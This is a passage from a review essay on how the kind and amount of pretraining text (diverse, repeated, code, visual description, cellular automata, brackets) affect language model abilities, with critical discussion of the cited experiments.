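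*Beyond Scale* (2023) reports that language models trained on a mixture of patents and medical papers did better on evaluation data than models trained on the same number of tokens from either source alone. But the comparison used only three data sets, and the mixture may have helped because it covered more of the vocabulary and subjects in the evaluation data. In that case, the better results would not necessarily mean that the models had learned a more general skill.

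*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) found less benefit from diversity. It compared French models trained to fill in hidden words, using either a sample selected for diversity or a random sample of similar size. After fine-tuning, neither kind of sample was clearly better overall. On two tasks, small diverse samples had an advantage over small random ones, but the advantage disappeared as the samples grew. A large random sample is probably already quite diverse. Both kinds of sample did about as well as the full data set, even with up to 94% less text, so these tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

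*CuraWeb* (2026) selected web text for quality, low redundancy and diversity at once. Models trained on 200 billion tokens of it averaged 48.1% on a set of tests, 1.8 points more than models trained on the best general-purpose alternative. The result doesn't show how much of that gain came from diversity.

### What a repeated token is worth

Repetition provides another test, because it increases the number of training tokens without adding any new content. Each pass through a body of text is called an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much fresh text would have lowered the loss as far as the repeats did:

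value of a repeated token = (fresh tokens that would give the same loss − unique tokens) / (all training tokens − unique tokens)

Suppose a model makes four passes over 1 billion tokens and reaches the same loss as it would from one pass over 2.5 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 1.5 billion fresh ones would have, so each repeated token is worth half a fresh one on average.

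In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. The value then fell, and the number of epochs at which repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones followed

epochs ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Too much repetition was harmful. About a quarter of the repeated runs that the researchers could check ended with a higher loss than runs that made a single pass over the same text.

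Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating data for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on new data. Chai and Xiong find that the number depends on conditions such as model size. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, so larger models use up a fixed body of text sooner. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also argues against a single rule, because larger data sets tolerate more epochs.

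The timing of repeats also matters. Repeating one part of the data several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out. That is a large difference, since Chinchilla used only about 0.66 bits per byte to encode Wikipedia.

Repetition in training does less harm with some kinds of text than with others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) held the share of high-quality text constant and replaced unique tokens with repeats. Going from one to four passes over mathematical text raised the loss only slightly, but results for Wikipedia text were much worse beyond two passes. One possible reason is that many mathematical texts use the same methods, so a model can still learn them from a smaller selection, whereas leaving out an encyclopedia article removes facts that the other articles don't contain.

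In fine-tuning, repeating data can work better than adding fresh data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over a small set of long worked solutions with one pass over a larger set, using the same number of training steps. The small set could give better results. A model already has most of the skills it needs before fine-tuning, so it may have less to gain from variety at that stage.

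The pretraining studies mostly measure loss, so they could miss harm that repetition does to rarely needed abilities.

### Training on 100 million words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, researchers train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

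The first winners, which used an architecture called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This is strong evidence that some linguistic abilities don't need a huge amount of text. But the competition concentrates on grammar, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out. The competition's main grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a similar incorrect one, so grammar is about as close to the training objective as an ability can be.

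Other tests in the competition cover the properties of everyday things, world knowledge and tracking objects as they are moved around in a story. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats the last two as supplementary because their results appear noisier. These abilities are further from the training objective, but the competition has not yet produced good evidence that models reliably acquire them from so little text.

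A model can be trained extensively on a small dataset. The 2025 BabyLM rules allowed ten epochs and unlimited computation, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries that used more computation generally did better. Entrants had not yet found an effective way to use images to make up for the smaller amount of text.

Results from larger models suggest that a model trained on 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, could learn to copy from its prompt but probably could not learn academic knowledge or school mathematics. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, the induction heads that do this copying can form after about 46 million tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law gives a loss of at least 2.78 for a model of any size, even if all ten passes were as good as fresh text. That is well above the threshold of about 2.2 that Du and colleagues found for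 tests of academic knowledge and school mathematics, though the comparison is rough because the two losses come from different text.

### What a huge amount of text provides

In his third factor, Nolfi treats the amount of training data as a cause in its own right, and it probably is one for abilities that seldom help prediction. If a skill matters for one token in a million, a model trained on 130 million tokens gets about 130 chances to learn it, while Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion, got about 1.4 million. Training on the smaller text ten times would give about 1,300 chances, but only 130 different examples.

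A huge body of web text also includes more kinds of tasks and more contexts for each fact, and this variety may matter more than the token count. In the regression experiments, extra sequences from too few tasks made models worse at new tasks, and in Behnia and colleagues' experiments, no amount of training made up for seeing a fact in too few contexts. Nobody has shown the same for a large language model, because nobody has trained one on trillions of unique tokens that contain only a few kinds of task. The amount of text a model needs to learn a rare skill should also depend on how the text was selected. If the skill mattered for one token in 1,000, then 1.4 billion tokens would provide the same 1.4 million chances to learn it that Chinchilla had.

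## Which kinds of text produce which abilities?

If text teaches abilities beyond language, different kinds of text should teach different ones, and researchers can test this by changing what a model trains on. Computer code, for example, contains many more worked-out procedures than the same amount of fiction, but far fewer descriptions of faces or furniture.

Researchers disagree about whether text is rich enough to give models abilities far from their training objective. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides. Ilya Sutskever has suggested that text may make other kinds of training data redundant, because language already covers the parts of the world that matter to people. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that text alone cannot produce genuine understanding. Knowledge of the visual world is a good test case because text can only describe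 what things look like.

### Learning about pictures from text

Some early evidence concerned color words (one of Nolfi's examples) and the layout of objects in space. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues reported that language models can write programs that draw objects and whole scenes with a sensible layout. Vision models pretrained on such drawings could then handle real photographs. But these findings don't show which texts the knowledge came from.

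In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models with 3 billion parameters each, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, mathematics, law, food or general web pages. They then attached an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. They first trained a small connecting network on a million captioned images, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged, then fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of them about images.

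The 16 tests fell into four groups: general questions about a picture, questions that need scientific or mathematical knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects or judging where things are in space. The best models on the vision-centric tasks, which all scored above 42%, had trained on code, mathematics or academic papers, or on text full of visual description, such as writing about art and food. Models trained on web pages did best on general questions and on reading text and charts. They also did best in a separate test of whether a model notices an object in a picture, especially a small one, perhaps because web pages mention a wide range of things.

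Next, Han and colleagues had another language model label passages from all the sources as reasoning, as visual description, as both or as neither. They varied the share of each kind from 0 to 100%. More reasoning text kept improving the scores up to a share of about 75%. A little visual description helped a lot, but adding more soon made hardly any difference. A finer search gave these average scores on the picture tests:

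| Share of reasoning text | 5% visual text | 10% visual text | 15% visual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| 60% | 31.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| 80% | 31.5 | 32.4 | 32.2 |

The best mixture was 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text. With 60% reasoning text, raising the visual share to 30% lowered the score to 31.6. The exact optimum is uncertain, because the researchers used one random seed and several mixtures scored within a few tenths of a point of the best. The benefit of some visual text is more reliable, since 15% visual text beat 5% at all eight shares of reasoning text they tried.

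They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used a mixture chosen for language tasks, with 20% code, 5% mathematics and 20% literature. The other used a "balanced" mixture with 35% code, 10% mathematics and 2% literature.

| Picture tests | Language mixture | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Scientific and mathematical knowledge | 28.4 | 29.0 |
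| Text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Vision-centric tasks | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 38.6 |

The balanced mixture did better in every group, but its gains don't match those in the smaller experiments, where code and mathematics mainly helped with visual reasoning. Here the vision-centric score barely moved, and the largest gains were on general questions and on text and charts, which depend more on perception. The balanced model also predicted text better on two standard tests, so it may simply have been a better model overall.

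Han and colleagues conclude that perception and visual reasoning have different origins. Across 105 of their models, scores on general questions correlated with scores on text and charts (0.37), and knowledge scores correlated with vision-centric ones (0.33), but the correlations between the two pairs were very weak. These correlations are modest, and tests with three different image encoders give better evidence. More reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy scores in much the same way with all three encoders, whereas the perception scores followed no common pattern. Removing perception examples from the fine-tuning data also hurt scores on general questions and on text and charts the most. Reasoning about pictures therefore seems to depend heavily on pretraining with text, and perception more on the encoder and the visual training.

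All these scores come from models that had already had some visual training, so they don't measure how much a model knows about the visual world before it processes any image. They do show that text can prepare a model to learn about pictures, and that some texts do this better than others. The reasoning that carried over was fairly weak. Raising the share of code-reasoning text from 0 to 100% made the models' explanations more than six times as long, but another language model judged only 9.5% of them logically sound, up from 4.5%.

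### Do models of text and models of images converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general reason why text might teach a model about the visual world. It proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. Photographs and sentences would both be shadows of the same world, and a good enough model could work out that world from either.

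To test this, researchers compare which things a model treats as similar. They take a set of images with captions, give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record each model's internal list of numbers for every item. For each image they find the k images with the most similar lists, and for its caption the k captions with the most similar lists. Then

overlap = (number of neighbors that appear in both sets) / k

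averaged over all the pairs. If k is 10 and the two models agree on three of a picture's ten neighbors, the overlap for that picture is 0.3. Two unrelated models would overlap by about k divided by the number of pairs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and ten neighbors, for which chance is about 0.01, and found more overlap with vision models in stronger language models.

Koepke and colleagues make the strongest case against reading this as convergence. With only 1,024 image-text pairs, two models may agree because each item has few possible neighbors. If the set contains just two pictures of cars, each will probably be a close neighbor of the other by any standard. In a larger set, a vision model might match a car with another seen from the same angle, while a language model matches it with another of the same make. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135 with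 1,024 image-text pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets.

The overlap between text and images stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the set, at 1% of all items. With 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbors for each picture, so agreement shows little more than that the models group cars with cars and dogs with dogs. With a million pairs, the advantage of stronger language models also disappeared at ten neighbors but returned at 1%.

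Short captions might explain the disagreement between text and image models, since they leave out most of a picture. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labeled photographs. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The researchers then ranked all pairs of photographs by similarity, once with each model, and compared the rankings. Rankings from text and image models matched only 51 to 58% as well as rankings from two vision models did. Within a single class, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85%, which is higher than one would expect if the models differed mainly on fine detail.

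The tendency of more capable language models to overlap more with vision models has also weakened. When ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, language models stronger than those in the original study overlap with vision models less than expected from the trend. The trend partly continues when ability is measured by two tests closer to plain text prediction.

Other critics accept more of the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected several similarity measures for the agreement expected without real alignment. After the correction, the evidence for convergence in overall structure mostly disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbors remained. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighborhoods covered about 1% of a small set, so the remaining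 agreement is again about broad categories.

In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues defended part of the original claim in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model, using detailed captions written by people. Language models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, overlapped more with the vision model. The correlation was 0.66 with the full captions, 0.59 with captions cut to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with noisier captions from Wikipedia. School mathematics scores had no significant link to the overlap, which makes sense if language and vision models share knowledge of things and not skill at calculation.

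The overlap reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. About 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions captured most of the overlap. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors, so their results don't resolve the objection about larger sets.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers found, for each word, the direction in a language model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the classes of an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto the other's, including for words and classes left out of the fit. When they rotated a word's direction into the text input of an image generator, the object in the picture changed. Since words and classes mostly name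 categories, this result is consistent with the models agreeing about categories and doesn't require them to agree about finer detail.

As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, no overlap score can show what a representation is about, because two models' representations may match when both depend on something that only correlates with the thing itself. The captions cause a related problem. Two captions containing the word "lighthouse" are similar even for a system with no information about what a lighthouse looks like, so some overlap is likely regardless of what the language model has learned. The evidence supports the view that text conveys which things exist and roughly which are alike, but it gives much less reason to think that enough text could replace images.

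### What code adds

Code could matter for reasoning because, unlike ordinary prose, it has to be exact, and predicting a program's next line requires knowing what each variable currently holds. Sahin and colleagues found that a model used largely the same attention heads for outdated variables in Python and for outdated beliefs in stories. A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues found that models trained on code are better at tracking things whose state changes, the ability in Nolfi's example of the chest and the key, although the study only compared existing models.

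An early experiment seemed to show that training on code has broad benefits. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters, one trained only on text and the other on text and about 50 gigabytes of Python. The model trained with code scored higher on all six tests, including analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and legal questions (28.7% against 27.0%). It also scored higher than a text-only model with 13 billion parameters on every test except logic.

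However, the comparison was not well controlled. The model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the smaller text-only model on about 26.5 billion, and the two used different tokenizers. Some of the differences were also tiny. On the logic test, the scores are all multiples of 1/22, so the gain from 36.4% to 40.9% probably came from one more correct answer.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) ran a much cleaner experiment for *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models with 374 million parameters, using five random seeds for each mixture. In one series, code replaced text, so the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0 to 90%. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added code, up to half of the total. For comparison with the second series, they also trained models on the same total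 number of tokens without code.

In one test, fine-tuned models had to turn a sentence into a formula. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes roughly eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake(on = bed)). The hard cases used familiar pieces in new positions, such as a phrase like "on the bed" attached to the subject when the training examples had attached it only to the object. On the simpler version of this task, code improved accuracy on the hard cases in both series, and adding code helped more than adding the same amount of text. According to the fitted line, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code.

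Code seems to have helped the models work out which word goes where rather than how to close their brackets, because the share of answers with matching brackets hardly changed. It also helped them multiply and add large numbers, although when code replaced text, this benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code.

But models trained with more code were worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared part of related words, understanding implied answers and answering general knowledge questions. This happened even when the amount of text stayed the same, so the loss of text can't be the whole reason. When code replaced text, multiple-choice scores across a large collection of tasks became more spread out and the best quarter improved, but the average did not change significantly.

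The February 2026 paper *The Magic Correlations* by Fan, Paparas and colleagues finds a similar split within common sense. The researchers trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures with 25, 35 or 45% code. Models trained on more code did worse on HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an everyday activity continues (a correlation of −0.80 or lower), and on PIQA, which tests physical intuition about everyday objects (−0.77 in the larger model). They did better on hard school science questions and on SIQA, which is about social situations (0.51 in the larger model). Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning.

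The evidence is stronger for the losses than for the gains. With nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.51 could easily arise by chance. The design also doesn't isolate the effect of code. When code's share rose from 25 to 45%, the share of web text fell from 65 to 25%, and the share of curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10 to 30%. The models may have lost physical common sense because they trained on fewer web pages, and the science scores may have improved because of the added papers.

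### Why studies of code disagree

| Study | Parameters | What happened to the text | Better with code | Worse with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | Kept, with code added | Analogies, law, code | None of six tests |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | Replaced in one series, kept in the other | Formulas, arithmetic | Word structure, implied meaning, general knowledge |
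| Fan and colleagues | 240 million and 1 billion | Code and curated text replaced web pages | Social situations, hard science questions | Everyday physical situations |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues tested only reasoning and programming, so they could not have found the losses in grammar and general knowledge that Petty and colleagues report. A study that averaged results across all these tests might find no effect.

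It also matters whether an experiment replaces text with code or adds code to the text. Replacing text shows how much a token of code helps compared with a token of text, which is what a developer with a fixed amount of computation wants to know. Adding code shows whether it helps when no text is removed, but the model also trains for longer. Separating the effect of code from that of longer training requires a third model, trained on an equal amount of extra text.

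The effect of adding code also depends on how much is already in the mixture. Petty and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 study by Aryabumi and colleagues, which used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that performance on language tasks fell once code exceeded 25%. Liu and colleagues found signs of a similar limit when they compared existing models. Fan and colleagues start at 25%, so their study may miss most of the benefit and find mainly the harm.

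The effect of a kind of text can reverse with model size. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, more code had almost no correlation with scores in Fan and colleagues' smaller model (0.12) but was correlated with clearly worse scores in the larger one (−0.68). Compared with lightly filtered web pages, pages filtered for educational content raised average accuracy on tests of this type by 5.0 percentage points in the smaller model and lowered it by 4.4 in the larger one. On science questions, the educational pages helped both models, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

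Short training runs may overstate how much code harms a model's language ability. In Han and colleagues' trillion-token runs, the model trained on more code and mathematics was worse at language tasks at first and overtook the other only after about 600 billion tokens. Petty and colleagues trained on at most 264 billion tokens, so they may have stopped too early to see a similar reversal. However, one pair of runs is weak evidence for this.

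### Which properties of code matter

If code helps because it is exact and orderly, other orderly text should help too. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* by damaging or rewriting code. They started with 120,000 tasks and solutions in ten programming languages. In some versions they removed all the spaces, gave the variables meaningless names, replaced keywords with nonsense or attached comments from unrelated programs. In others, a language model rewrote each solution as pseudocode, as a flowchart, as numbered steps in plain English or in an invented programming language. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version, in 3,331 experiments.

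Nearly every change to the code made the models somewhat worse. Changes to structure, such as removing spaces, did more harm than changes to names and comments, especially in mathematics and programming. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code outside programming, even though they use far fewer tokens. Steps written in plain English generally did worst. Code with absurd or misleading comments still worked surprisingly well.

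This suggests that a compact, explicit layout of the steps matters more than whether the code can run or its comments can be understood. But Waheed and colleagues class removing spaces, pseudocode and flowcharts all as structural changes, so their comparison of structure with meaning mixes harmful changes with nearly harmless ones. The programming language made only a small difference. Python tended to be best for tasks in ordinary language, and Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

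These were fine-tuning experiments, and the models had probably already trained on a lot of code. A flowchart may help such a model use a skill it learned from real programs, so the results don't show that flowcharts could have taught the skill in pretraining.

### Documents that show a method

Code may be useful partly because it contains written-out methods that other texts only mention. This fits with a finding by Ruis and colleagues, who traced models' answers to mathematical questions to documents that demonstrate a method.

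Because the researchers could not retrain a model without each document in turn, they used gradients to calculate how giving a document slightly more weight in training would have changed the model's parameters, and how that change would have affected the probability of an answer. To check this method, they removed the examples it ranked as most influential and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

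One type of question asked for the slope of the line through two points, which is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). For the model with 35 billion parameters, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 questions included code or a formula for this calculation. For the model with 7 billion parameters, this was true of 16 questions. These documents included a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line and a multiple-choice geometry problem with its solution.

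A document that strongly influenced how the models answered one slope question usually also strongly influenced how they answered others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such link, as one would expect if each fact comes from its own few documents. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning mostly showed no link either, so similar wording doesn't explain the result, although similar formatting of the steps explains some of it. The models also relied less on any single document when they reasoned than when they recalled facts.

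Influential documents for the mathematical questions came disproportionately from code and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Stack Exchange supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as expected from its share of the data. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely. This is consistent with Petty and colleagues' finding that code helps with some tasks and hurts others. Ruis and colleagues don't know which kinds of code help and which hurt.

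The 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the study could have missed rare documents from which the models may have learned the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the questions needed only simple calculations and the sample contained many of the intermediate results, which had little influence. They also looked only at pretraining data, although the models that gave the answers had been fine-tuned.

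It is less clear how widely models can apply a method they learned from text. In this study, documents that influenced slope questions mostly had no similar influence on other types of mathematics, so the models seem to have learned separate methods for different types of problems. But Han and colleagues found that models trained on more code and mathematics became better at answering questions about pictures, which suggests that something more general can also carry over.

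## Does the training data have to be human language?

If code can help a model answer questions about pictures, some of what a model learns from text has little to do with the text's subject. The training data may not need a subject at all. Researchers have tested this by training models on meaningless sequences, such as strings of brackets or the changing patterns of cells in a grid.

Nolfi's second enabling factor is that written language is symbolic and does not magnify small differences, which would give it an advantage over many other kinds of data. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, start from the rival idea that text is good training data because of its structure and not its meaning. If so, other richly structured data should work too.

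### How predictable is text?

Nolfi is right that compounding errors make long-range prediction very hard. If a robot's estimate of its position is off by one millimeter and the error doubles with every movement, the estimate is off by more than a meter after ten movements. But during training, a language model gets each correct token before it predicts the next one, so its errors don't build up. If the robot could correct its estimate in the same way after every movement, its error would never exceed two millimeters.

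The symbolic nature of text probably matters more. A model receives every earlier token exactly, whereas a sensor measures a position only approximately.

Small differences in text can have large effects too. Adding "not" to "the jury found her guilty" changes most of what the rest of a news story is likely to contain. Text also isn't especially predictable in absolute terms. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would give the right token a probability of only about 16%, as a geometric average. Nolfi doesn't provide a measurement comparing text with physical systems, so his claim is hard to test on text.

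### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a system in which small differences can grow although every step follows a simple rule. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbors is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

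| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |

A row of seven 0s would have stayed all 0s, so changing one cell at the start changes four cells three steps later. Anyone who knows the rule can still predict each next row perfectly.

Three cells, each 0 or 1, can have eight combinations of values. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules soon produce a uniform row, and others produce a repeating pattern. Chaotic rules produce disorder, and a few "complex" rules produce patterns that are neither regular nor disordered.

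Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate GPT-2 models on data from different automaton rules. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks, so performance relied on the processing learned from the automaton. Two of the tasks were to continue sequences of colored shapes, and another was to predict strong players' chess moves.

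Models trained on chaotic or complex rules generally learned the shape tasks faster than those trained on uniform or repeating patterns, and models trained on complex rules did best at chess. The correlation between the complexity of a rule's output and the speed of learning was 0.73 on the easier shape task and 0.39 on the harder one. But a few chaotic rules, including Rules 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the harder shape task and on chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data is hard to predict but not too disordered.

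The evidence for a decline at the chaotic end comes from only a handful of rules, and disorder may not be the cause. Rule 150 sets a cell to 1 when an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbors) were 1 at the previous step. Knowing one or two of the three values gives no information about the result, which makes such a rule hard for a network to discover. Baherwani and colleagues' models had trouble with a similar task.

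The researchers also measured how quickly two nearly identical starting rows diverge, the property Nolfi has in mind. As with complexity, data that magnified small differences usually made better training data, not worse. Another result fits Nolfi's view better. Models trained to predict the next row did better on the other tasks than models trained to predict five rows ahead, where small differences have had more time to grow.

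Predictability alone is not enough, because the models learned least from the most predictable rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) draws a more precise distinction, between structure in the data that a learner with limited computing power can extract, which it calls epiplexity, and content that looks random to such a learner. A uniform row contains little of either. The output of a good random-number generator has almost no structure that such a learner can extract, even though a short program produced it. Chaotic systems also produce a lot of this apparent randomness, which partly supports Nolfi. But on this account, text is good training data because it contains so much structure that a model can extract, not because it is easy to predict.

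### Automata before text

Lee and colleagues used automata for pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on artificial sequences before the usual pretraining on text. Each automaton is a 12-by-12 grid of cells, and each cell has ten possible states. A small neural network with random, fixed weights computes each cell's next state from the 3-by-3 block around it. The researchers cut every grid into 36 squares of four cells and treated each square as a token.

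Every training sequence comes from a different random network, so memorizing one rule doesn't help. The model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the next one, which is a form of in-context learning.

After 164 million of these tokens, the researchers reset the model's representations of individual tokens, since squares of cells have no counterpart among words. They kept the rest of the network and pretrained it on ordinary data. They report the results as perplexity, which is another way to express the loss:

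perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 14 equally likely tokens. Models with 1.6 billion parameters ended with these perplexities, where lower is better:

| First phase | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Neural cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
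| Web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

Training first on the automata lowered perplexity on web text by 5.7%, a drop of about 0.06 nats, or 2%, in the loss. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, the improvement was 6%, and the model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. A first phase of automata even did better than a first phase of 1.6 billion tokens of text, which was almost ten times as much data.

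Reasoning improved much less. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. With a single attempt, it rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. On a selection of BIG-Bench tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with one attempt fell slightly.

Lee and colleagues suggest that automata beat text because a model that starts on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words often occur together, whereas a model that starts on automata has to infer rules from the start. But the comparison may have been unfair to text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, point out that earlier studies treated the text in the first phase as a separate training run and then restarted the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. This restart made the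 final loss worse in their own experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law predicts that adding 1.6 billion tokens to the 9 billion of web text would by itself lower the loss by roughly 0.03 nats, about half the reduction achieved with automata.

Stern and colleagues also reproduced one of the main experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Changing only the scale of the random numbers that the token representations start from then improved the model without automata by 9.0%. When they made the same change to the model with automata, the two models were indistinguishable.

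Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out such an explanation. Copying only the average statistics of the automata-trained weights into a new model lowered its perplexity from 17.83 to 17.77, while the full method lowered it to 16.32. But this control did not cover the setting changed by Stern and colleagues, who did not tune the amount of automata training under the new setting. Some benefit may therefore remain, but much of the original gain seems to have come from correcting a poor starting point.

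### Matching the complexity of the data

To control how complex their automata were, Lee and colleagues compressed the output of each one with gzip, a program that replaces repeated stretches with short references to earlier ones:

gzip ratio = 100 × compressed size / original size

The ratio is low for a grid that soon stops changing and high for a disordered one. Automata with ratios above 50% helped most with web text, while those between 30 and 40% helped most with code. Web text itself has a ratio of 60 to 70%, while code has a ratio of only 32%, presumably because programs repeat the same keywords, names and layouts. The researchers therefore propose matching the complexity of the artificial data to that of the real data.

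This is plausible, since a model trained on regular patterns may learn to predict exact repetition, which is more useful for code than for prose. But gzip gives its highest ratios to noise, so a high ratio can't be a general sign of useful structure. The proposal also fits poorly with another of Lee and colleagues' results. Data from two-state automata is simpler than data from automata with ten or fifteen states, but it kept improving the model as the amount of automata training grew, while the benefit of the more complex data leveled off.

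In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on automata and then on English, Dutch and Chinese, and found that noise limits the benefit. Automata with 16 states gave a lasting reduction in the loss, but the advantage of noisier ones with 256 states had disappeared after 220 million tokens.

### Brackets, copying and sorting

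Brackets have something in common with grammar. In "The keys that the man lost are old", the verb "are" belongs with "keys", and a whole clause stands between them, much as one pair of brackets can enclose another. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested whether practice with such patterns prepares a model for language. They compared four artificial languages:

| Language | Example | Rule |
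|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | Every bracket closes |
| Nested brackets | ([{}]) | The last to open is the first to close |
| Crossing brackets | ([{])} | Every bracket closes, but pairs may cross |
| Copying | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

Crossing brackets worked best. A model with a billion parameters reached the same loss with 33% fewer total tokens, including the brackets. Random strings made models worse, so the benefit did not come from extra training alone. Too many crossing brackets also did harm, and the best amount for a smaller model was about 30 million tokens.

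Hu and colleagues think the benefit arises because the model learns to handle nested structure and reuses this skill for the grammar of sentences. They found that attention heads from the bracket phase were still important for grammar tests after training on text. But all four languages, including copying, improved grammar scores, even though copying involves no nesting and did not lower the loss on text.

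The 33% figure comes from a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages with three random seeds per setup. In English, the smallest models gained in all three runs in seven of eight setups. In Albanian, they did so in only one of eight, and in most of the other setups some runs gained while others lost. The results also depended on the tokenizer.

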